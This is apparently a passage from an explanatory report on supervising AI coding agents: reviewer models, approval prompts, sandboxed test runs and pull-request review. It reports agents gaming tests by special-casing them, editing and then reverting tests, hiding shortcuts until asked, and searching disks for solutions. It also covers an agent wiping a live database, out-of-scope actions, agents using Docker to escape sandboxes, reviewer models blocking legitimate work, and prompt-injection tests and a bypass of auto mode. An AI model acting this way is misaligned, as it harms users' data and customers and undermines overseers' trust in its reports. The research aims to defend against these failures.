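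In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and the Chinese agent Qwen Code, on the same 128 tasks. They recorded each reviewer's decisions while the agents worked. They then resubmitted the recorded actions, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved during the work | Approved on resubmission, original request | Approved on resubmission, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked on resubmission, before and after stating limits |
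|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The three rows aren't a ranking, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. Yang and colleagues also altered Codex's usual set-up by making it request approval for changes inside the sandbox.

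These miss rates partly result from how the test works. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to remove old files, but the answer key allowed it to remove only that user's own files, a limit no reviewer could have known about. A cautious reviewer could still have blocked the action as unclear, and Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

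Using a stronger reviewer model from the same company did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in a separate set, up from 23.

Stating the limits worked far better, and it also improved the agents' behaviour. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with the limits included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. These limits were complete because they came from the answer key. A real developer will sometimes forget one, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete limits. Still, few precautions take so little effort. From the train, the developer could type: "The payment test is failing, please fix it. Change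 only this repository and the test database on the laptop. Don't use any other database, server or login."

The added sentences make clear to both the agent and the reviewer that a production migration isn't allowed. They don't enforce that rule, so the limits on files, credentials and network access are still necessary.

### Attacks by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic hired two outside firms to test auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Apollo then tested the updated version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed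 about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The other firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July 2026. It ran each of 72 scenarios ten times and counted an attack as successful if it would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data.

| Product and model | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
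| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

In bypass mode, which has no reviewer, Claude Code's own model stopped almost every attack, so the Claude Code results give little evidence of the reviewer's effect. For Codex, auto-review cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds.

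Anthropic paid for the test and published it alongside its own product announcement, so the comparison between companies needs care. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't in the results. It also connected both products to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Running the same scenario ten times still tests only one attack. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

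Willison asked for more independent confirmation, but in the first outside result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got harmful code past auto mode. Willison (2026) reported this later in August in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* and agreed with Rehberger that unattended agents need a sandbox. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports three or four successes in five runs of each version, which is a tiny sample. The attack wasn't among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that auto mode handles familiar attacks well but that a determined attacker can still find a new one.

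### Whether a model should guard a model

Some security specialists object to using a model to review an agent's actions. Pik (2026) argues in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that a reviewer model can reach different decisions on the same case, and that it can judge only the information it receives. If planted text leads the agent to take an action that looks like part of its task, the reviewer has no sign that anything is wrong. Pik's company, Backslash Security, sells additional controls for coding agents, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

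A sandbox that blocks the production database does so every time, but Claude Code's reviewer can decide differently on the same action. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to the reviewer three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16.

However, fixed rules can't account for what a user meant. A rule can forbid deleting branches from the shared server, but deciding whether "clean up old branches" included them takes judgement. People can make that judgement, but they are inconsistent too, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. Pik accepts that the classifier is almost certainly better than the tired human it replaces, but wants fixed controls and activity logs around it. That seems right. Reviewer models are useful for judging intent, but actions that must never happen should be impossible, or at least blocked by a rule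 that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The vendors say much the same. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

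### Judging a command on a phone

Approval prompts often lack the information a person needs to review an action carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line, while richer displays, such as a list of changed lines, usually appear only for file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information.

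The same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" removes, so the command deletes the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another. Nobody could tell from the command alone which of these it would delete.

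Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project without internet access. It records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which addresses it tried to contact. A reviewer model receives a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep or undo them. In 102 tasks where a project's tool did hidden damage, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval. In 102 matching tasks with harmless tools, Caper blocked the command in only 1%. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models, so its figure doesn't describe the product as sold. Caper can't undo anything that has left the isolated copy, so it would need a stand-in for the payment company's test service.

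None of these studies measured approvals on phones, but a phone makes several of the difficulties worse. The developer can't open the Makefile in another window, long commands don't fit on the screen, and the developer may be distracted while travelling. Codex sends terminal output and diffs to the phone, which helps if the developer reads them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets, though their survey doesn't establish that inspecting diffs made them more careful.

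If a request isn't clear, the developer should refuse it, give a reason, and ask the agent to show the script first. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, since otherwise the agent may look for another command that does the same thing. Replying "No, and don't change any database except the test one" makes that less likely than tapping "Deny".

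### When bypass mode is reasonable

Bypass mode removes approval delays and lets an agent work overnight. In the talk *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison argued both that developers should always use it and that they should never use it, because he had got "enormous value" from unrestricted agents but worried about the risks. These positions are easier to reconcile when we consider where the agent runs. In a disposable container with made-up orders, no useful credentials and no open internet access, an unrestricted agent can damage little except its own work.

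On the payment laptop, a single bad command in bypass mode could reach everything in the developer's account. The main argument for bypass mode was that it avoided constant interruptions, but reviewer models have weakened that argument. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Some of those blocks will have been false alarms, but the agent usually only has to try again.

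### Approvals for the payment test

On the restricted laptop, Codex will probably need to leave the sandbox only a few times to fix one test. Sending those approval requests to the developer's phone works if the developer expects few of them and reads each one. Auto-review is better for a task that would produce dozens of requests, because few people would still read each one carefully by the fiftieth.

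| Proposed action | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Read or edit the shop's code, or run the payment test in the sandbox | Nobody needs to approve it |
| Change the test database | Nobody, if the developer can easily rebuild it |
| Download a newer version of a library | The developer, after checking the name and version, or a reviewer model |
| Record the finished change in Git | The developer, after looking at the diff |
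| Contact an unfamiliar website | The developer, who should refuse unless the task plainly needs it |
| Send a message or post a comment under the developer's name | The developer, after reading the text |
| Use the SSH key or the cloud login | Nobody should approve it for this task; the sandbox should block it |
| Run a migration on the production database | Nobody should approve it from the phone |

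Engineers at two of the companies in Vorwerck's article make the same exception for messages. One reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and the other has told auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. A wrong line of code in the repository is easy to reverse, but a colleague may read a wrong message before the developer can correct it.

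## Running tests on the developer's machine

On the restricted laptop, the payment test can run in the sandbox without anyone's approval. But running a test suite means running whatever code it contains.

### What a test run executes

When the agent runs `pytest`, Python executes the code in a settings file called `conftest.py`, if the project has one, and then the code in the test files. The tests load the shop's own code, which loads its libraries. Many projects run a build script first, and a newly installed package can run code during installation. On an unrestricted laptop, all of this code can access everything the developer's account can, including the SSH key and the cloud login.

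Jha and colleagues' scale of agent autonomy places an important boundary between proposing edits and running commands. An agent that only proposes edits can harm the repository only if the developer accepts them. Once it runs commands, tests and package installs, a flaw can reach the developer's machine and any connected service. Even a test of a safety feature can do damage, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

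Suppose the agent runs the payment test on the laptop as it was before the developer restricted it:

1. The test's set-up code looks for a test database address in an environment variable. The developer's own terminal has this variable, but the agent's session doesn't, so the code uses the settings file instead.
2. The settings file contains the production address, user name and password. The test connects.
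3. The set-up code deletes every row in the orders table, so that the test always starts from the same state.
4. The test creates a made-up order and checks the total.

The customers' orders are gone after the third step. The agent ran only one command, a single test that most people and reviewer models would allow. The fault was already in the project, but the developer had never triggered it.

### The database lost in July 2026

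A developer lost a live database on 28 July 2026 after an agent treated it as disposable. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the start of the developer's Reddit post, which says they tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it and it wiped the entire database "within 10 mins". They added that the weaker models they had used to build the project "never wiped my database".

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, gives the fullest sequence:

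1. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. They connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, hosted by the company Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content.
2. The agent wrote some temporary scripts and ran commands from Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure.
3. It ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the "shadow database".
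4. Prisma emptied the database and began to rebuild its tables from an outdated folder of migrations.
5. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame.

A shadow database is a temporary database in which Prisma replays a project's past migrations to see what structure they produce. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, the tool normally creates and deletes it automatically. Many hosted databases don't allow this, so the developer has to supply the address of a database, which Prisma then empties. The documentation warns that using the main database's address might delete all the data. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, confirms that Prisma wipes the database on every run without a confirmation prompt. The word "diff" in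 the command makes this easy to miss, because comparing two things doesn't normally change either of them. A developer asked on a phone to approve the command might well have done so.

The reset hit all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 tool records, 21 comparison set-ups, and its data on users and their reviews. The tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared completely because the old migrations had never included them. Backups saved only part of the data. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest, partly from copies that survived elsewhere, but rebuilding the site and refilling the database took unplanned work.

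Madden, writing for Prisma, argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. Prisma benefits from this argument, since the post promotes Prisma 8, which has no shadow database. Still, a post on Railway's forum, *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, is evidence for the argument. The user, azarapersi, describes losing a live business's data through the same command and mentions no agent. Azarapersi had no backups, and Railway could not restore the data.

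The tool was only part of the cause in July. The agent also supplied the wrong address, which it could do only because the developer had given it access to production.

Madden also describes a case closer to the payment laptop, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables because the project's settings file pointed at production. Prisma's warnings didn't help, because the error message included the option that bypasses them. If the payment test fails because of a missing column, an agent in a project that uses Prisma might reasonably try `migrate dev`. Prisma's *Development and production* reserves that command for development databases, and the command sometimes prompts the user to reset the database.

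### Isolating a test run

A developer can prevent most of this damage by preparing the test run in the following order:

1. Make a separate working copy. Git can put a second copy of the project in another folder, so the agent's edits don't mix with the developer's unfinished ones. Files that Git doesn't track, often including the settings file, stay behind. If the failure depends on uncommitted changes, the developer has to copy them across.
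2. Create a throwaway database with made-up orders, and give the tests a login that works only there. Use a test key for the payment company. The set-up code should also refuse any database address that isn't on a short list, so that a missing variable causes an error and not a connection to production.
3. Install pinned dependencies, which are libraries at exact versions. A lock file can record each version with a fingerprint of its contents, so that the installation fails if someone has altered a package. This doesn't help if the recorded version was already malicious, so the installation should run without credentials too.
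4. Cut off the outside network for the test run itself. Codex cloud uses the same order, with installation before the agent phase. The payment test then needs either an exception for the payment company's test service or a saved copy of its replies.
5. Let the agent run one fixed test command.
6. Set a time limit that also stops any programs the tests have started. Otherwise, a test that waits for a database that never answers could hold up the agent all night.

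Valente's small agent Ark has a simple version of the fixed command. Its model can call `run_tests`, but the call takes no input, so the model can't change the command or add arguments. The loop also stops after a set number of rounds. A commercial agent usually has a full shell, so the developer would put the test command in a script that the agent can run but not edit. The sandbox still has to stay on because the script executes test files that the agent can change.

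*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, used a stricter set-up that a developer could copy. Each run had its own container with no network, a read-only system disk, limits on memory and processing power, and a 15-minute time limit. Each command had to finish within 60 seconds. Ghosh copied the agent's files out only after the container had stopped, so the agent could no longer alter them. Blocking the network mattered even when agents worked honestly, because some tried to download a library that the task didn't provide.

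### Several agents on one machine

Developers often run more than one agent at a time, and the agents can interfere with each other even if none of them can access production systems.

The shop's test server probably listens on a fixed port. If one agent has already started the server, a second agent's copy can't use that port and fails to start. If the second agent overlooks the error, its tests connect to the first agent's server and may pass without testing the second agent's changes.

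Agents working in the same folder can overwrite each other's edits. Separate folders prevent that, but the agents may still share a build cache or a temporary file with a fixed name. A shared database causes more confusing failures. One agent's tests might empty the orders table while another's are counting orders. The second agent's test then fails, and the agent may change correct code to make it pass. If one agent adds a column, another agent's tests may pass only because that column exists.

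When several agents run tests at once, each needs its own working copy, database, port and temporary folder. Containers can provide most of this, but the developer should start them, because Pillar Security found that agents with access to Docker could use it to get around their sandbox. Running several test suites at once also slows the laptop down, so a time limit that suits one agent may stop a healthy test when four agents are running.

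### How agents game tests

A safe test run can still give a misleading result. Suppose the payment test orders three mugs and expects a total of £32.40, but a rounding error makes the total £32.41. The agent could fix the rounding, but it could also change the expected total to £32.41, mark the test to be skipped, or add a line that returns £32.40 whenever someone orders three mugs. The test no longer fails after any of these changes, but only fixing the rounding stops the shop from overcharging customers.

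*The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "test-oracle tampering" for changes to the tests or their expected results, and "visible-test overfitting" for code written to fit the visible tests. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which a model achieves the measured result without doing the intended work.

Ghosh measured how often models cheat to pass tests, using tasks from an existing benchmark, ImpossibleBench. Some tasks had one test with a wrong expected value, and others had tests that contradicted each other. No correct program could pass either kind, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All of Sonnet's passes were among the 90 tasks with a single wrong value (43%), and each time it had written a special case for the wrong test.

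Impossible tasks also occur in real projects, where some tests are wrong or out of date. A developer who asks an agent to make such a test pass has unknowingly given it an impossible task.

In 52 cheating runs, neither Sonnet nor Opus mentioned the special case while working. But when Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and anything the user should know, the three models disclosed it in all 55 cheating runs.

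Adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions also made a large difference on the same 60 tasks:

| Sentence added | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 of 60 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 of 60 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 of 60 |

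The sentences hardly changed Sonnet's results on the solvable versions of 30 tasks. They have to be there from the start, because in 16 of the 55 cheating runs the model wrote the special case before running any test. Ghosh tested all four sentences on Sonnet but only the AI-reviewer sentence on Haiku, whose cheating runs fell from 2 to 1, too few to show an effect. All the tasks involved writing a single function. ImpossibleBench found that on larger projects models also edited the tests themselves, so Ghosh's results may not carry over fully to a repository like the shop's.

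Agents that can't solve a problem may also search the machine for the answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, in a container with the solutions removed. Nearly every model searched for the finished fix, first in the project's history and then across the disk. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, and Gui tested no GPT models. The container held nothing worth finding, but Gui notes that the same search on a developer's workstation would reach the home folder, other repositories and credentials. Restricting what the agent can read therefore matters even when nobody is attacking it.

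### Larger projects and weaker tests

An agent can pass every test it has, without obviously cheating, and still build something that doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

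The researchers defined the gap as Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test, where *s*_val is the share of visible tests passed and *s*_test is the share of hidden tests passed. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 55% of the hidden ones has a gap of 43 points. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by roughly 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small tasks had large gaps.

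One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of test inputs and expected outputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between passing the tests and working correctly as reward hacking, but this seems too broad. An agent that tries to build a database and fails to make the parts work together hasn't necessarily gamed the tests. Either way, the developer gets a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

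The tests that agents write can also be weak. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, analysed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents, including Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit checks of the result. Such a test might run payment code and pass as long as nothing crashes, even if the total is wrong. Banik classified the changes by the form of the code, so the figure may include edits to files that already had the important checks.

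*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines fixes that projects had accepted from agents for slow code. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they gave no evidence that the fix had worked.

### Code that passes but isn't acceptable

Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, also care about matters that tests rarely cover. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the models' scores for the reviewers' strictness.

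Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Across all tasks, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did. Some rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the original problem.

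The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments. Newer models probably do better, but they still fall well short on stricter measures. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers write the grading criteria, and a solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says blocking criteria cover faults that a maintainer would treat as a hard stop. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% in October 2026. The scores are weighted, not shares of acceptable solutions, so they can't be compared directly with METR's figures. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin.

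A correct, well-written change can still be unwanted, and no test suite can check whether developers want it. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) finds that developers most often rejected agents' fixes over their relevance, and next most often over faulty implementation.

### Checks that reveal a misleading pass

Each of these checks can catch something that an ordinary passing run hides:

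| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the diff of the tests, expected results and test settings | Weakened, changed or skipped tests | Special cases in the shop's code; test edits that the agent has reversed |
| Look through the log of every edit | Test edits that the agent has reversed | Special cases, unless someone reads the code too |
| Restore the original tests and settings, and run them on a clean copy | A pass that depended on altered tests | Code that fits only those tests |
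| Run hidden tests with different inputs | Special cases, and features that don't work together | Any behaviour the hidden tests don't cover |
| Run the agent's new tests on the old code | Tests that pass with or without the fix | Tests that check for the wrong result |
| Ask the agent for a final report | Shortcuts that the agent discloses | Anything it leaves out |

The diff must include more than the test files. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that a leftover `conftest.py` could change reported results even after a benchmark had restored its original tests. The log can show edits that are missing from the final diff. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed the wrong test, ran it and then changed it back, so the final diff did not show the edit.

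A second model can help review the agent's work. In Ghosh's study, a model judge caught all 55 cheats and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, while fixed rules caught only 27 of the cheats. The judge was also Sonnet 5.5, and the cheats were easy to recognise, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do on a large project.

From the train, the developer can add two sentences to the request: "Do not special-case tests to make them pass. If the test itself looks wrong, leave it alone and tell me." When the agent reports a pass, the developer can ask what it changed and whether there is anything they should know. At home, they can run a test they kept outside the folders the agent can read, such as one for an order of seven mugs with a discount.

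If the hidden test fails, the fix isn't necessarily wrong. OpenAI found that tests written for one change can be so strict that they reject other valid solutions. The developer may have to work out the correct total by hand before deciding whether to change the code or the test.

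## Proposing changes for review

When the payment test passes, the repaired code still exists only on the laptop. To get it into the shop, the developer or the agent opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before anyone merges it into the shared code. If the agent worked unattended, this may be the first time a person looks at what it did. Jha and colleagues treat this step as a separate security boundary, because a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked for it.

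### From edited files to a pull request

The usual path has seven steps:

1. The agent starts a new branch from the latest shared version, so that its work doesn't touch the main code. On a laptop, someone also has to check that the developer's own half-finished edits don't end up in the proposal.
2. It records its changes as commits, which are saved steps with an author and a message. The commit should name both the agent and the person who gave it the task.
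3. Someone pushes the branch to GitHub.
4. The agent or the developer opens the pull request as a draft, which colleagues can read but GitHub won't merge.
5. The description explains what was wrong, what changed and what the agent left alone.
6. The test evidence gives the exact command, the result, and whether the new test fails on the old code.
7. The developer reads the whole diff, marks the draft as ready and asks one named colleague to review it. If the request goes to the whole team, everyone can leave it to someone else.

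For the payment test, the description might read:

> The shop rounded fractions of a penny up, so some totals were a penny too high. It now rounds to the nearest penny. This change edits one line in `totals.py` and adds one test, which fails on the old code. All 14 payment tests pass on a clean copy. Refunds are untested. Codex wrote this at my request, and I have read the diff.

The reviewer should check the pull request's description against the diff. Agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes, according to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs that follow agents' pull requests.

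### Whose name is on the change

Git labels each commit with the name and email address in its settings, which on a laptop are normally the developer's. If the agent also pushes with the developer's saved login, GitHub shows the developer as the author of everything. A colleague can't tell that an agent wrote the code unless the agent or the developer adds a note.

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so a developer whose account opened one still needs a colleague's approval. But if the agent opens the pull request from its own account, GitHub treats the developer as a separate person. The developer's approval can then satisfy a rule that requires an independent reviewer, even though nobody else has looked at the change. An agent on the developer's machine might also submit that approval itself, using the developer's login.

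GitHub has closed this gap for Copilot cloud agent, its hosted coding agent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number. GitHub also makes Copilot the author of the commits, lists the requester as co-author and links each commit to the session log. The agent has also signed its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). A signature confirms where the code came from and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't confirm the code's quality.

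A team that gives its laptop agents their own GitHub account needs a rule that someone other than the person who requested a change must review it. The requester picked the task and wants it finished, so they are closer to an author than to an independent reviewer, though their reading of the diff is still valuable.

While on the train, the developer can read the diff and approve the commit on the restricted payment laptop, then push the branch at home. That way, the agent doesn't need a GitHub login for a one-line change.

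### Who may push, who may approve and when checks run

Many teams use continuous integration (CI), in which servers automatically build and test each proposed change, often using their own credentials. GitHub calls its version Actions and calls the instructions for each job a workflow.

| Agent | Who pushes and opens the pull request | Whose approval counts | When automated checks start |
|---|---|---|---|
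| Copilot cloud agent | The agent pushes to a single branch and opens a draft, which a person must mark as ready | Anyone the repository's rules accept, except the requester | After someone with write access clicks a button, unless an administrator has removed this step |
| Claude Code cloud session | The agent pushes; the user can open the pull request from the session | The repository's rules decide | The repository's settings decide |
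| Codex cloud | The agent presents a diff, which the developer can turn into a pull request | The repository's rules decide | The repository's settings decide |
| Claude Code, Codex or a Cursor worker on a laptop | The developer, or the agent with whatever login it can use there | The repository's rules decide; the developer counts as the author if their account opened it | As for the developer's own pushes, often at once |

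GitHub can impose stricter rules because it runs both the agent and the site. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (GitHub, 2026) explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows don't run until a person approves them. An administrator can remove this requirement to get test results faster, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or access to the secrets stored for its workflows.

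GitHub doesn't pause workflows this way when a push comes from the laptop under the developer's login. If the team's workflows start on every push, the agent's code can run on the company's servers, with the company's credentials, before anyone has read it. The developer should therefore check for edits to `.github/workflows/` before pushing. GitHub gives reviewers the same advice about Copilot's changes, but those reviewers can read the changes before the workflows run.

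After a pull request is open, Claude Code's auto-fix feature can watch it and push further changes when a check fails or a reviewer comments. If a comment is ambiguous or concerns the program's design, Claude asks the user first. Claude replies to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, with a label that identifies Claude Code. Anthropic warns that some teams have automation that comments trigger, so a reply from Claude could set off a change to the company's servers.

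An agent can also push more code after a reviewer has approved its changes. GitHub can dismiss the approval when this happens, but for ordinary reviews the team has to turn this on. Otherwise, a colleague might approve ten lines, and fifty more that the agent added later could be merged under the same approval.

### How often projects accept agents' changes

Most research on agents' pull requests uses one public collection, described in *AIDev* (2026), with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 GitHub repositories. Many studies use only the 33,596 pull requests from repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that Codex wrote 21,799 of this smaller set and Claude Code only 459, so its averages mostly describe Codex. The records also end in the summer of 2025, so they may not reflect how current agents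 perform.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that repositories with at least 500 stars merged 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents, or 61%. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only agent pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, 7,156 in total. Projects accepted 61.6% of those from Devin, 68.0% from Copilot and 74.5% from Cursor. These rates don't directly compare the agents' abilities, because each agent may have received different tasks from different users.

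Projects generally accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which this held even when the same people submitted both Claude Code changes and human-written changes to the same projects. Projects also accepted large changes less often than small ones.

A merge is weak evidence of quality. *Merged, Not Measured* cites earlier work in which most of Claude Code's pull requests were merged, but nearly half needed human revision first. It also cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards. Rejections are hard to interpret too. In a sample of 717 closed pull requests, researchers could find no visible reason for a third of the rejections.

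### How closely people look

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of the 33,596 pull requests received no review. AI tools alone reviewed 59% of the rest, people alone reviewed 10%, and both together reviewed 31%. So people took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests.

However, much of this comes from which repositories the agents were working in. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories, 29% of the agents' had no review, compared with 35% of the people's. A human reviewer took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with fewer than 2% on people's.

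*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed public repositories over a longer period. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 that share had dropped to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. For people's pull requests, it rose from about five hours to eight.

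Who did the reviewing matters as much as whether anyone did. These are the average shares of each project's merged pull requests over the whole period:

| People who reviewed it | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

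The first row is higher than the 12% for early 2026 because it includes the earlier months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones. The meaning of the second row, as with self-approval, depends on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it is an independent reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than people's. If the agent is a tool, that person is checking their own work, and independent review has fallen sharply. Agarwal and colleagues say that both readings are defensible. For a team deciding whether to trust its approvals, it is safer to treat the agent as a tool.

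Projects that merged some work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of their bug fixes. They probably reviewed test changes less often because tests don't affect customers directly. But agents sometimes alter tests to make them pass, so an unreviewed test change can hide a bug in code that does affect customers, such as payment code.

The trend towards more review may not last. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to an agent.

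### What public repositories can't show

Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to companies. Companies keep most of their repositories private, and their rules may be stricter or looser than an open-source project's. Their developers may also discuss a change in person or in Slack, which leaves nothing on GitHub to count. The researchers also warn that comments don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

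AIDev recognises agents' work by special accounts, labels and data in the commits. If an agent on a laptop pushes under the developer's name without a label, researchers will probably count its work as human. The studies may therefore be least informative about agents on laptops, where authorship is hardest to see.

There is even less evidence on security defects. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by describing them to an AI, in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability. But the audit counted whole applications, and a large application has many places for a flaw. The result doesn't show how likely a single pull request is to contain a vulnerability, or whether a human author would have done better. Merge rates don't show this either, because maintainers can merge a vulnerable change without noticing the flaw.

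### What another model catches

A team can also have a model review the code. This model reads a finished change and comments on it, whereas the reviewer models in auto mode and Auto-review decide on individual actions.

Detection rates vary widely between tests. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 584 pull requests with known defects. The best agent found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

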